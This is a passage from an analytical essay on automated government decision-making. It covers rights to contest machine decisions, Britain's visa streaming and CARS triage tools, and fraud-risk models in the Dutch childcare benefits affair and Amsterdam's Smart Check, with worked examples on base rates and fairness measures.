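A person doesn't strictly have to make the original decision for its reasons to be contestable. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Such a right requires reasons that the affected person can challenge and someone with the power to act on the challenge. It therefore matters most at the review stage, and it requires disclosure at the evidence and determination stages. It also applies to selection for investigation if being flagged has consequences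 of its own.

A related reason is that someone should answer for the result. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, start from the public's expectation that a judge or social worker will follow the law, treat people equally and protect their rights. Nobody reviews most official decisions, so the public has to trust that officials have absorbed these principles, and it needs a real way to act on its distrust when they haven't. Parliament can question an official and a department can dismiss one, but they can't question or dismiss a program.

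The person held responsible need not be the one handling the file. If a bad rule affects 40,000 claims, it is much better to hold the department head who approved it responsible than a referee who signs a dozen rulings an hour. But for one man's deportation, an officer who read his case and can be asked about it is a better choice than a department head who has never heard of him. Accountability is therefore a reason to name a person responsible for the system at every stage, and a person responsible for the individual case at the adverse determination and execution stages.

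Huq also mentions that keeping people involved slows the state down. Automation makes power easier to use, so governments may use it more. His example is lethal drones, but the same applies to debt recovery. If an officer must read each file before a demand goes out, a department can't send half a million demands in a weekend. This delay is desirable for some tasks but not for others, such as paying pensions.

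### A judge who could change places

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American legal scholars, argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement, an idea they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial for theft, but software never could. Because the argument rests on equality between citizens, better technology does not answer it.

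The argument that decisions should be made by people who could face the same decision themselves works much better for a jury than for an immigration office. A citizen who decides removal cases will almost never face removal from her own country, so the roles were not reversible even before offices used software. The argument fits welfare better than immigration, because a caseworker can lose her job and have to claim benefits herself. In either field, it applies only to judging a person, not to clerical tasks such as cropping a photograph.

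A defender of keeping a person in the decision could make the weaker claim that an officer, unlike a machine, knows what it is like to be frightened or to lose a home. That difference is real, but it is an argument for empathy. Huq responds that giving officials more room for empathy also gives them more room for bias, which is harder to find and correct in a thousand officials than in one program.

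### The case against a general right

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Huq's article is the fullest argument against the idea behind this right. He first argues that some human involvement is always present, because people design every system and choose its data. The right therefore has content only if it requires human judgement *after* the software has classified someone.

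He then asks how that extra step would affect everyone's cases. Reviewers cost money and make new mistakes, and he cites studies in which officials who overrode risk scores made the predictions worse. Wealth and education are probably better predictors of who appeals than machine error is. Undeserving applicants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will therefore appeal along with the Catherine Taylors, and a reviewer can't cheaply tell them apart. If an Elizabeth wins a benefit on appeal, a needier person may go without that money. If the software leaves out something important, he would rather correct the software, which helps everyone, than correct one file. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

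Coglianese treats an office of officials as a "human algorithm", prone to fatigue, prejudice and groupthink, and says that an agency should compare it with the available digital one. American courts already assess procedures using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which balances the private interests at stake, the gain in accuracy and the cost to the government. He observes that this test almost automatically favours a more accurate machine, since it will usually be cheaper too. He thinks the test is too narrow, and recommends a checklist on which officials rate each option against several criteria without converting them all into money.

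Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also rejects this right, concluding that it has failed on every ground from accuracy to dignity, but wants the law to foster human agency in other ways. By contrast, Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to justifying the use of machines by pointing to human flaws. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of flaws leaves out.

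Huq argues persuasively against a general right to a human decision, since it would be odd to require a person for every simple approval. But his argument is much weaker for the gravest decisions, partly because he measures success by the overall mix of errors. When absolute rights are at stake, a government may not offset a wrongful removal against savings elsewhere.

The other is that his evidence comes largely from fields where outcomes eventually become known, at least for some people. He cites an estimate that replacing judges with machine forecasts could cut repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%. Researchers can estimate this because the police record new arrests. Governments rarely find out what happened to the asylum seekers they sent home, so nobody can show that a model trained on past asylum decisions predicts danger better than the officers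 who made them. Huq's own conditions exclude such cases, because he says that machines are inappropriate where the state lacks data on what it wants to predict.

### How inconsistent officials are

Still, inconsistency among officials is a problem for anyone who defends human decision-making. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, examined American asylum decisions and found that Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

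Decisions about benefits show the same pattern. Coglianese reports a 2011 study of the judges who hear disability claims for the US Social Security Administration. The fifteen most active judges in one Dallas office granted anywhere from under 10% to over 90% of claims. Three of them granted no more than 30%, and three granted more than 70%. The agency sharply disputed parts of the study.

A gap that wide implies a minimum number of errors, even if nobody knows the right answers. If the lowest and highest Dallas judges had heard the same 100 claims, they would have disagreed on at least 80. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so together they would make at least 80 errors, an average of 40 each. This assumes that the claims they actually heard were similar, and because these are the two most extreme judges, we can infer little about a typical one. Even so, claimants assigned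 to either judge had good reason to prefer an automated decision.

Human discretion can also make an existing system less consistent. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

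The spread between judges doesn't show that a machine would decide correctly. A program that refused 95% of Colombians would be consistent, but it would treat them all as the harsher Miami judge does. A model trained on all the judges' decisions would roughly reproduce their average, which is fairer between applicants but no closer to the truth if most judges share the same mistake. A court could also reduce the spread without automating the determination, by publishing each judge's grant rate or sending a sample of cases to two judges who don't see each other's answers. Software could help by finding the outliers.

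### One system for everyone

Inconsistency helps applicants in one way, because a second official may see their case differently. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman have developed an argument about what happens when applicants lose that chance.

Creel and Hellman start with private employers and lenders. They say that an employer who uses an arbitrary criterion, such as the colour of applicants' shoelaces, does not wrong the people it rejects merely by doing so. The employer is serving its own aims badly, and it has no duty to applicants to pursue those aims well. Racial discrimination is wrong for a different reason. But if most employers buy the same software, most will reject the same people. Exclusion from a whole area of life is a serious harm, and an arbitrary criterion can't justify it. Even a useful criterion may not justify so much exclusion. Competing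 products may not prevent it, because developers who train on the same data tend to reproduce the same mistakes.

Their remedy is to have software pick a model at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. Each model is right about 999 people, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. With random selection, Juan and Alice both sometimes get one.

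The argument changes when the state is the only decision-maker. Its first step no longer holds, because a government, unlike a private employer, isn't free to pursue its own aims badly. It owes applicants a lawful and reasonable decision, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs the applicant. The worry about scale also seems redundant at first, because only Canada can grant Canadian residence, and that was already true when clerks used paper.

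But the state used to exercise its monopoly through many different people. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who qualify for a visa, officers wrongly refuse 20% of applicants, and anyone refused applies again, up to three times in all. If each officer judges independently, officers refuse 200 people the first time but only 8 all three times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). A model that wrongly refuses only 5% would refuse 50 people the first time and, if their circumstances haven't changed, the same 50 every time. The model makes a quarter as many errors on first applications but permanently shuts out about six times as many qualified people.

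Real officers are less independent than this because they share guidance and prejudices, and the second officer can usually see the first refusal. Repeated attempts also help people who don't qualify. So the advantage of many officials is smaller than 8 against 50, and it could vanish if each one follows the last. But the effect could be larger if several agencies shared a fraud flag, because a family might then lose both its benefits and its housing through one error.

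Randomising between models is a less attractive remedy for a government than for an employer. Asylum seekers with identical claims would get different answers because of a random draw, and people make much the same complaint about Miami. The argument applies better to review, where whoever re-examines the case should not depend on the system that made the first mistake. A sufficiently different model could provide some of the same protection as a human reviewer, although a person is less likely to have learned from the same data.

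### What people will accept

Public opinion affects whether a right gets into law, although it can't settle whether a decision is just. Shany (2023) identifies three things that have justified new human rights in practice (moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support) and applies them to the right to a human decision.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four scenarios: health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or a mortgage. Participants rated human and automated decision-making on a scale from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable, and explained their answers. Participants significantly preferred human decisions in three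 of the four scenarios.

Participants' explanations resemble the philosophers' arguments. They valued human judgement, understanding of context and attention to things that numbers don't capture. They saw machines as efficient and apparently objective in structured tasks, and worried about bias in both people and machines. The survey also asked them to choose between imperfect systems, such as a hiring tool that favoured brunettes but was otherwise accurate and an unbiased one that made more mistakes. Preferences depended heavily on context, so a department can't safely assume that people who accept automation for one decision will accept it for another.

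The scenarios did not cover visas, asylum or benefits, so the results are only indirect evidence about those decisions. The participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers did not know which of them had faced an automated decision of the kind they rated. People whose own status is at risk might be more wary of machines, or more wary of officials.

Acting on a preference for human decision-makers can also lead to worse results. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The people who made the decisions instead found far fewer.

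In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese predicts that the preference for human decision-makers may fade, and that the public may come to demand a right to machine decisions. He points to customers who happily use eBay's automated system for resolving disputes, and to claimants who wait years for an official to hear their case. The claimants are the better example, because eBay disputes involve little discretion and small losses. Someone who has waited three years for a disability hearing might reasonably accept an immediate approval from a machine, but still want a person to hear the case if the machine would have denied it.

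## May a machine decide how closely each application is examined?

In triage, software sorts the files before a person decides each case. The sorting can determine who reads a file, how long they spend on it and what they expect to find, so leaving the decision to a person may not satisfy the arguments for a human decision. Britain sorted visa applications this way for five years, and government inspectors recorded in some detail how the software's ratings affected the officers who made the decisions.

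### Britain's visa streaming tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced its "streaming tool" in 2015. Staff entered an applicant's details, and the tool rated the application Green (low risk), Amber (medium risk) or Red (high risk). It was an Access database that scored a list of factors, not a trained model. Bolt (2020) reported in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* that the factors included nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, reason for travel and travel history. The tool also used twelve months of data on "immigration harm" by groups of similar applicants, such as breaches of visa conditions.

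An officer then granted or refused the visa, but the rating determined how quickly the officer worked. An earlier report by the same chief inspector, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), gave the daily targets and results for visit visas at the Croydon office in south London. The minutes in the table are based on an assumed seven-hour day spent entirely on decisions.

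| Rating | Decisions expected per officer per day | Minutes per decision | Applications, January–February 2017 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 5.6 | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 35 | 12 | 3,662 | 18.92% |
| Red | 25 | 16.8 | 6,421 | 51.41% |

Officers refused Red applications about 14 times as often as Green ones. That doesn't prove the ratings caused the refusals, because a tool that worked well would put more of the weak applications in Red. Officers also gave visas to nearly half of the Red applicants, so they weren't simply following the ratings. The Home Office maintained that the rating only indicated risk, and that officers still assessed the credibility and evidence of each application.

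However, officers could agree with the rating more easily than they could disagree. By 2019, they needed a manager's approval to grant a Red application, or to refuse a Green one when no adverse information had turned up, but not to refuse a Red or grant a Green. Internal guidance warned against setting an expected grant rate for each rating because that could cause unconscious bias, but the rules on managers' checks stated that "Green cases should normally fall to be issued". When inspectors disputed some decisions in 2017, managers appeared to use the ratings to defend them.

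In his 2017 report, Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool" through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. The Home Office strongly rejected this. After a second inspection, Bolt was confident that officers did not automatically refuse Red applications. He was less sure that they considered every Green one on its merits, because the targets were high and Croydon was granting 99.5% of Green visitor applications from Africa, against 55% of Red ones. The evidence that the rating had replaced the officer's judgement was therefore strongest for Green applicants, who benefited from it.

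Applications to settle in Britain offer a partial comparison, because officers had the same target of 12 a day whatever the rating. In early 2017, Croydon granted 72.22% of Red settlement applications and 62.5% of Amber ones. These figures are weak evidence that the colour mattered less once every file got the same amount of time, because they could come from as few as 18 Red and 8 Amber applications. A proper test would give officers the same files with different ratings or no rating.

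### How refusals can feed later ratings

The Home Office's guidance listed "previous refusals" among the standard components of streaming. In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the streaming tool in court. According to Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, they argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully on the basis of race and contained feedback loops that could lead to more discriminatory decisions.

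In an invented example of such a loop, two countries each send 1,000 applicants, and 100 from each would break the terms of their visas. The tool first rates everyone from Country A Red and everyone from Country B Green. Officers who examine files closely catch more of the rule-breakers, but they also find more reasons to refuse genuine visitors.

| | Country A (Red) | Country B (Green) |
|---|---|---|
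| Rule-breakers refused | 60 | 20 |
| Genuine visitors refused | 90 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 15% | 3% |
| Rule-breakers among those admitted | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 80 of 970 (8.2%) |

Applicants from the two countries are equally trustworthy, but Country A's refusal rate is five times as high. If the tool counts refusals as evidence of risk, Country A stays Red the next year, and the officers' own decisions appear to confirm the rating. Data on what visitors did after they arrived would instead suggest that officers should examine applicants from Country B more closely. Even that data would be unreliable if enforcement teams mostly checked people from Country A.

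The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled on either ground, so it remained unsettled whether the tool could lawfully use nationality. British equality law allows a minister to authorise officials to examine applications from some nationalities more closely, and such an authorisation was in force while the tool was in use.

The first replacement sorted applicants by four criteria: they had travelled to the United Kingdom or Ireland, or lived in one of various European countries, in the last five years; the trip would cost them no more than 10% of their annual income; they, or whoever was paying, had worked for the past two years; and they would stay for less than a month. Applicants who met at least three were classed as "non-complex" and went to a junior officer, while the rest were classed as "complex" and went to a more senior one.

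None of these questions mentions nationality, but they affect some countries more than others. A woman in Manila who earns the equivalent of £6,000 a year fails the cost test if her trip costs more than £600. If she has never been to Europe, she fails the travel test too, and her file is classed as complex however honest she is. But she could at least understand why, which she couldn't if she were given a colour based on secret scores.

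In October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities whose applications would be examined more closely. A month later it launched a partly automated system, now called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). Neal found that CARS appeared to comply with equality law, but that the Home Office needed to do more to keep it compliant.

CARS is still in use. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, reported that it classed 896,185 visit visa applications as complex between January 2024 and June 2025, or 21.2% of the total. Its risk profiles rely mainly on asylum claims by people who had previously received visas and on refusals for deception, such as submitting false documents. A refusal for deception is better evidence of risk than a refusal in general. But officers will find more false documents in the files they examine closely, so closer examination probably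 still feeds back into the risk profiles, though less than before.

The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool. Tuckett's report agreed that it makes the work more efficient, but found that it affects how much scrutiny an application receives. Officers also said that their daily targets were challenging, and meeting some of them meant deciding applications without requesting checks that might have helped. An applicant with a complex case could therefore remain under suspicion because officers did not request the checks that might have cleared her.

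### When an early sort settles the outcome

Article 22, the EU rule on significant decisions made solely by software, suits a process with one decision, but triage is only one step in a longer process. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) calls this problem multi-stage profiling and identifies five complications.

Automation can be selective, so that people are adequately involved overall but barely involved in some cases. A regulator who looked only at the average could miss those cases. Under Croydon's 2017 targets, officers had nearly ten minutes for the average visit visa application but less than six for a Green one. In Istanbul, officers averaged as many as 137 decisions a day in November 2016, which left just over three minutes for each.

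It is also unclear which steps count as decisions. The officer's grant or refusal clearly does, but the Red rating might too, since it determines who gets extra checks. The answer may depend on whether the law counts the effects a rating could have or only those it did have. Suppose the tool rates two applicants Red, and one gets her visa on time while the other is refused after a long wait. Only the second has suffered a serious effect, even though the tool treated them identically.

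The fourth complication, and the most important for triage, is that an early automated step can rule out some outcomes before a person is involved. In the clearest example, an employer's software discards 900 of 1,000 job applications and passes the rest to a manager. The manager makes a real choice among those 100, but the software has already rejected the others. Under streaming, an officer decided every application, but a Red rating could still have the same effect if it delayed a wedding guest's visa until after the wedding.

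Binns and Veale warn that attention to the last step can distract from the importance of the earlier ones. They expect courts and regulators to struggle to find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. A rule requiring an officer to make the final decision would have changed nothing in the British system, because an officer already made it.

### The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool

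The Home Office also uses triage on people already in the country. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, or what action to consider. *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (Ozkul, 2023), a survey of systems across Europe, lists IPIC among tools for risk assessment and triage. It describes the tool's purpose as identifying and prioritising irregular migrants, people without permission to be in the country.

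In November 2024 the Guardian reported on IPIC documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained from the Home Office. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one with a click. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and said that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation on its merits.

Asking officials why they disagree can help developers find mistakes. But, as in Nevada's plan for benefit rulings, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, so the department can't treat a low rejection rate as proof that the recommendations are good. It could reduce this problem with little extra effort by also requiring a short explanation for a random sample of acceptances.

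The most recent criticism comes from the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Its October 2026 report, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), draws on expert interviews and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. Chiusi calls IPIC opaque and accuses officials of routinely citing national security to refuse or redact information about immigration technology. The report recommends a public register of government AI tools and strict regulation of high-risk tools before they are used.

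The report also argues that these technologies are biased against vulnerable migrants. That claim covers everything from facial recognition to surveillance towers, so it doesn't establish how often IPIC makes mistakes, or about whom. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because government inspectors have made a milder version of it. Tuckett's report accepted that the Home Office must stop applicants from getting around legitimate controls, but said that people would inevitably mistrust CARS while its risk profiles remained secret.

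### Delay and faster handling

Sorting saves time. Suppose officers spend 12 minutes on each of 100 unsorted files, or 1,200 minutes in total. If sorting lets them spend 6 minutes on each of 75 simple files and 18 on each of 25 complex ones, they need only 900. The 300 minutes saved are enough for about 16 more complex files, so everyone could get an answer sooner. But if the department cuts staff instead, or uses the time to speed up simple cases further, people with complex files may gain nothing.

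Demand for British visas recovered in 2022 after the pandemic. Managers told inspectors that by October they had begun to clear the queue of non-complex applications, but that complex ones were taking longer. They blamed the delay on the difficulty of the work, recruitment problems and outside pressures.

Older figures show how large the gap can be. In 2018 the Home Office aimed to decide nearly all straightforward settlement applications from abroad, many of them from spouses and other relatives, within 12 weeks. Calculated from the quarterly totals in Bolt's 2020 report, officials met that limit in 98% of straightforward cases but only 39% of non-straightforward ones. "Non-straightforward" meant that a case needed more information, which is different from a Red rating, and some of the delay was unavoidable. Even so, about 6,600 applicants waited longer than 12 weeks, and the published standard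 did not cover them.

That exemption gives a busy office a reason to misuse the label. In January 2017, inspectors found that 33 of the 88 applications Croydon had put in one "complex" category did not belong there. They also suspected that Sheffield staff had overused the label when work piled up later that year. An internal Home Office review found no evidence of this and attributed about a thousand complex cases to a court judgment.

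The harm of delay depends on what someone is waiting for. An extra week makes little difference to a tourist with flexible dates, but an extra six months keeps a married couple apart. In *The Computer Says So*, Schwarzmann (2024), a lawyer who represents migrants, points out that a tool can label an asylum application non-urgent and leave the applicant waiting months or years. She writes that the Home Office had never told any of her clients that it had used such a tool, so they couldn't have asked for a different priority.

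In enforcement, faster processing can be harmful. If IPIC moves someone to the front of the removal queue, that person may have less time to find a lawyer. A department should publish waiting times for each rating and let people ask to have their case heard sooner or, in a removal, later.

### What makes triage safer

The safest criteria are based on the work a file needs. A file with documents in Portuguese should go to someone who reads Portuguese, and if an applicant will lose a job offer on Friday, someone should look at the file before then. Criteria that predict whether a person is dishonest are much riskier, especially when they rely on what other people of the same nationality did. The Home Office would reply that some groups break the rules more often and that ignoring this wastes officers' time. That may be true, but the figures should come from how visitors behaved, not from how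 often officers refused them.

Hiding the rating from the officer would reduce confirmation bias, but the way files are distributed can still reveal it. In Sheffield, junior officers handled Green and Amber student and work applications while senior officers handled Red ones, so a senior officer would have known the rating without seeing a colour. To prevent this, the department would have to mix some low-risk files into the senior officers' work.

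Officers would also lose useful warnings if the department hid everything. A better approach is to give them the specific fact and leave out the overall rating, because a rating such as "Red" gives officers and applicants little to check or answer. If an officer is told that "this telephone number appeared on three fraudulent applications", she can check whether it is true, and the applicant can explain that the number belongs to her travel agent.

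Managers at Croydon mostly checked decisions that went against the rating. They did not routinely review Green applications that were granted or Red ones that were refused, where any mistakes caused by trusting the tool would appear. Re-examining a random sample from both groups would help find these mistakes. With 165 applications from each group, checked at the slower pace used for Reds, this would have taken one officer about 13 working days over those two months. If 5% of the Red refusals were wrong, the sample would probably have revealed about eight of them. The officer would have to re-examine the files without seeing the rating or the first decision.

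The department could also select some new applications at random and examine them all equally closely, whatever their rating. This would cost more and would put some low-risk applicants through extra checks. But it would show how often close examination leads to refusal in each group, without the distortion of examining some groups more closely than others.

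## May a machine choose whom to investigate?

Triage sorts every file, but selection for investigation picks out a few people who must then show that they have done nothing wrong. A benefits office has too many claimants to check them all, so ranking claims by risk seems sensible. How well it works depends heavily on how rare fraud is.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them commit fraud. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones.

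| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| **Total** | **6,500** | **93,500** | **100,000** |

The model wrongly flags only one honest claimant in 20, yet three-quarters of the people it flags are honest because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones. If only 0.5% of claimants committed fraud, 93% of those flagged would be honest. At a fraud rate of 2%, the model would have to clear more than 98.3% of honest claimants for most of its flags to be correct.

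A flag is therefore a decent reason to look at a claim (the chance of fraud is 12 times the average) but poor evidence against the claimant. The harm to the 4,900 honest people depends on what the office does next. If it asks for one document and keeps paying, most of them lose an afternoon. But if it stops the benefit of anyone who doesn't reply in full, and half of the honest people don't, perhaps because the letter confused them, then 2,450 honest people lose their benefit. That is more than the number of frauds caught. If all 1,600 frauds lose theirs too, the office has stopped 62% of the claims it investigated, and it may well take that as proof that the model works.

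### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents childcare benefit in advance, usually before anyone has checked the claim, and reclaims any excess later. This makes the system easy to abuse. In the best-known case, a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The outcry strengthened an existing political push against fraud, and in 2013 the benefits office, then part of the tax service, began using a risk classification model.

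The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in its 2020 investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model compared each claim with past examples of correct and incorrect claims, using a few dozen indicators such as the distance between the home and the childcare, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand but could not see which indicators had produced the score. The Dutch model only selected claims for review, whereas the software in Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated the alleged debts itself.

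One indicator was whether the claimant was Dutch. The authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory, and could document it from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax service said it dated from 2013. A Dutch claimant with a second passport counted as Dutch, so the model did not single out dual nationals, although people often describe the affair that way. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported that the authority also objected to inspectors keeping records of second nationalities and using them to decide whom to investigate, which they did outside the model.

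Dropping the nationality indicator did not remove the other biases from the earlier selection. A government analysis in 2022 found that another indicator, "age-BSN", named after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. According to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*, 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores went to households with incomes below €20,000. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all claimants had incomes that low, especially as the model also covered rent benefit, which is meant for people on low incomes.

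Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's later study of what happened to the people selected, reports that the model picked almost 93,000 claims between 2013 and 2019, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The model was meant to find incorrect claims, which are presumably much more common than fraud, so its real success rate was probably better than the 25% in the example. But staff could also stop a benefit because a letter went unanswered, and judging by the files, this happened often.

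In a sample of 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and staff had then stopped, staff had sent 92 letters asking for information. They got no full reply to 88 but sent only 6 reminders, although the law required them to send a reminder and wait again before stopping a payment. For some types of case, the office stopped the benefit in the same letter that reminded the parent to reply. If staff then trained the model on such claims as examples of incorrect ones, the model would have become better at finding people who don't answer letters.

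Other rules made the consequences much worse. Officials could label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could deprive them of an affordable repayment plan. They applied this label after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections, or 12%, compared with 0.9% for rent benefit. During some periods, they applied it automatically to any debt above a set amount, using the size of the debt in place of evidence of intent.

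The debts were large because the office read the childcare law as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs lost the entire benefit for the year, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. For example, a mother who received €10,000 towards a €12,000 bill but could not document €500 of her own €2,000 share would have had to repay the full €10,000. The rule applied regardless of how the office had come to examine her file.

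Officials also had their own ways of choosing whom to investigate. An organised-fraud team followed up tips from the police, health inspectors and other tax departments. The tips were often about a childcare agency, and the team then examined the parents who used it. Staff requested those parents' nationalities, and in two cases they obtained data on every claimant of a particular nationality. The data protection authority found this discriminatory as well.

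Dienst Toeslagen examined whether selection by the model led to harsher treatment by comparing 1,200 claims chosen by the model with 1,200 chosen in other ways. The comparison for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. For childcare benefit, the comparison group consisted of claimants with high benefits, whom the office had long considered risky. In the model's group, 146 of 500 people were later recognised as victims of the affair, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. These figures exclude a subgroup chosen because its members were recognised victims. However, people in the model's group more often got a marker that sent any later change to their claim to manual checking (233 of 600, against 186).

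The office's own staff did the sampling, though two professors oversaw the design and results, and nobody re-examined whether the individual decisions were right. Still, the near-identical figures suggest that the office's treatment of families caused the harm, whichever method had selected them. The figures don't show that the model was sound, because the study did not test whether it had picked the right people. The model exposed a disproportionately foreign and poor group to an office that mistreated everyone it investigated.

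The scale of the affair also suggests that many families were harmed without being selected by the model. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 were later recognized as victims, but the parliamentary inquiry described in DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) found that the tax service had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents.

The 93,000 selections led to only 3,700 objections, about 4%, and 334 court appeals. But in the childcare sample, the office granted 46 of the 67 objections and requests for revision from people the model had selected. Most of these complaints were therefore at least partly justified, and an office that judged its accuracy by the number of complaints would have missed this.

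### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a selection model that would avoid discrimination. In 2025, journalists who had obtained its code and test results published an unusually full account of the attempt. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, is the technical part of that account. When Lighthouse Reports investigated similar systems earlier, Rotterdam said it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's family benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

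Smart Check scored new welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows developers how much each factor adds to a score. The 15 factors did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some factors could act as substitutes for these traits. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

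The city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data can easily flag too many people when used on ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model was partly learning caseworkers' opinions.

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Its original model gave these results:

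| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

On the second measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and on the other three it was harder on everyone else. The measures conflict because the groups differed in how many people counted as worth investigating. The rates in the table imply that it was 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others. A short formula connects them:

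false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [w ÷ (1 − w)] × c

Here p is the share of the group worth investigating, w is the share of flags that are wrong, and c is the share of real cases that the model catches. The last row of the table gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same w and c but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the example at the start of this section included a second group of 100,000 claimants, of whom 4% commit fraud. If the model again catches 80% of the frauds and the same share of its flags are wrong, it flags 3,200 frauds and 9,800 honest people. That is 10.2% of the honest people in the second group, compared with 5% in the first. An honest claimant in the second group is about twice as likely to face an investigation because more of the other people in her group commit fraud. Equalising the risk for honest claimants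 would require either making flags less reliable in one group than in the other or catching a smaller share of one group's frauds.

No imperfect model can satisfy every definition of fairness when the underlying rates differ between groups. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. That is a little too strong, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

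Amsterdam chose the third measure, the share of the whole group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but honest applicants might prefer the fourth, which gives the chance that someone who has done nothing wrong will be flagged. The third is calculated over the whole group, including people who had something to find.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers had different biases, wrongly investigating women more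 often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

The developers then reweighted the training data. Among the files labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to files of people with Western nationalities and less to files of people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse among the remaining files. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and being labelled as worth investigating, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. Other gaps grew, including the one between full-time parents and everyone else.

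From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, although the model was meant to reduce it, and investigations were barely more likely to find something than when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the model.

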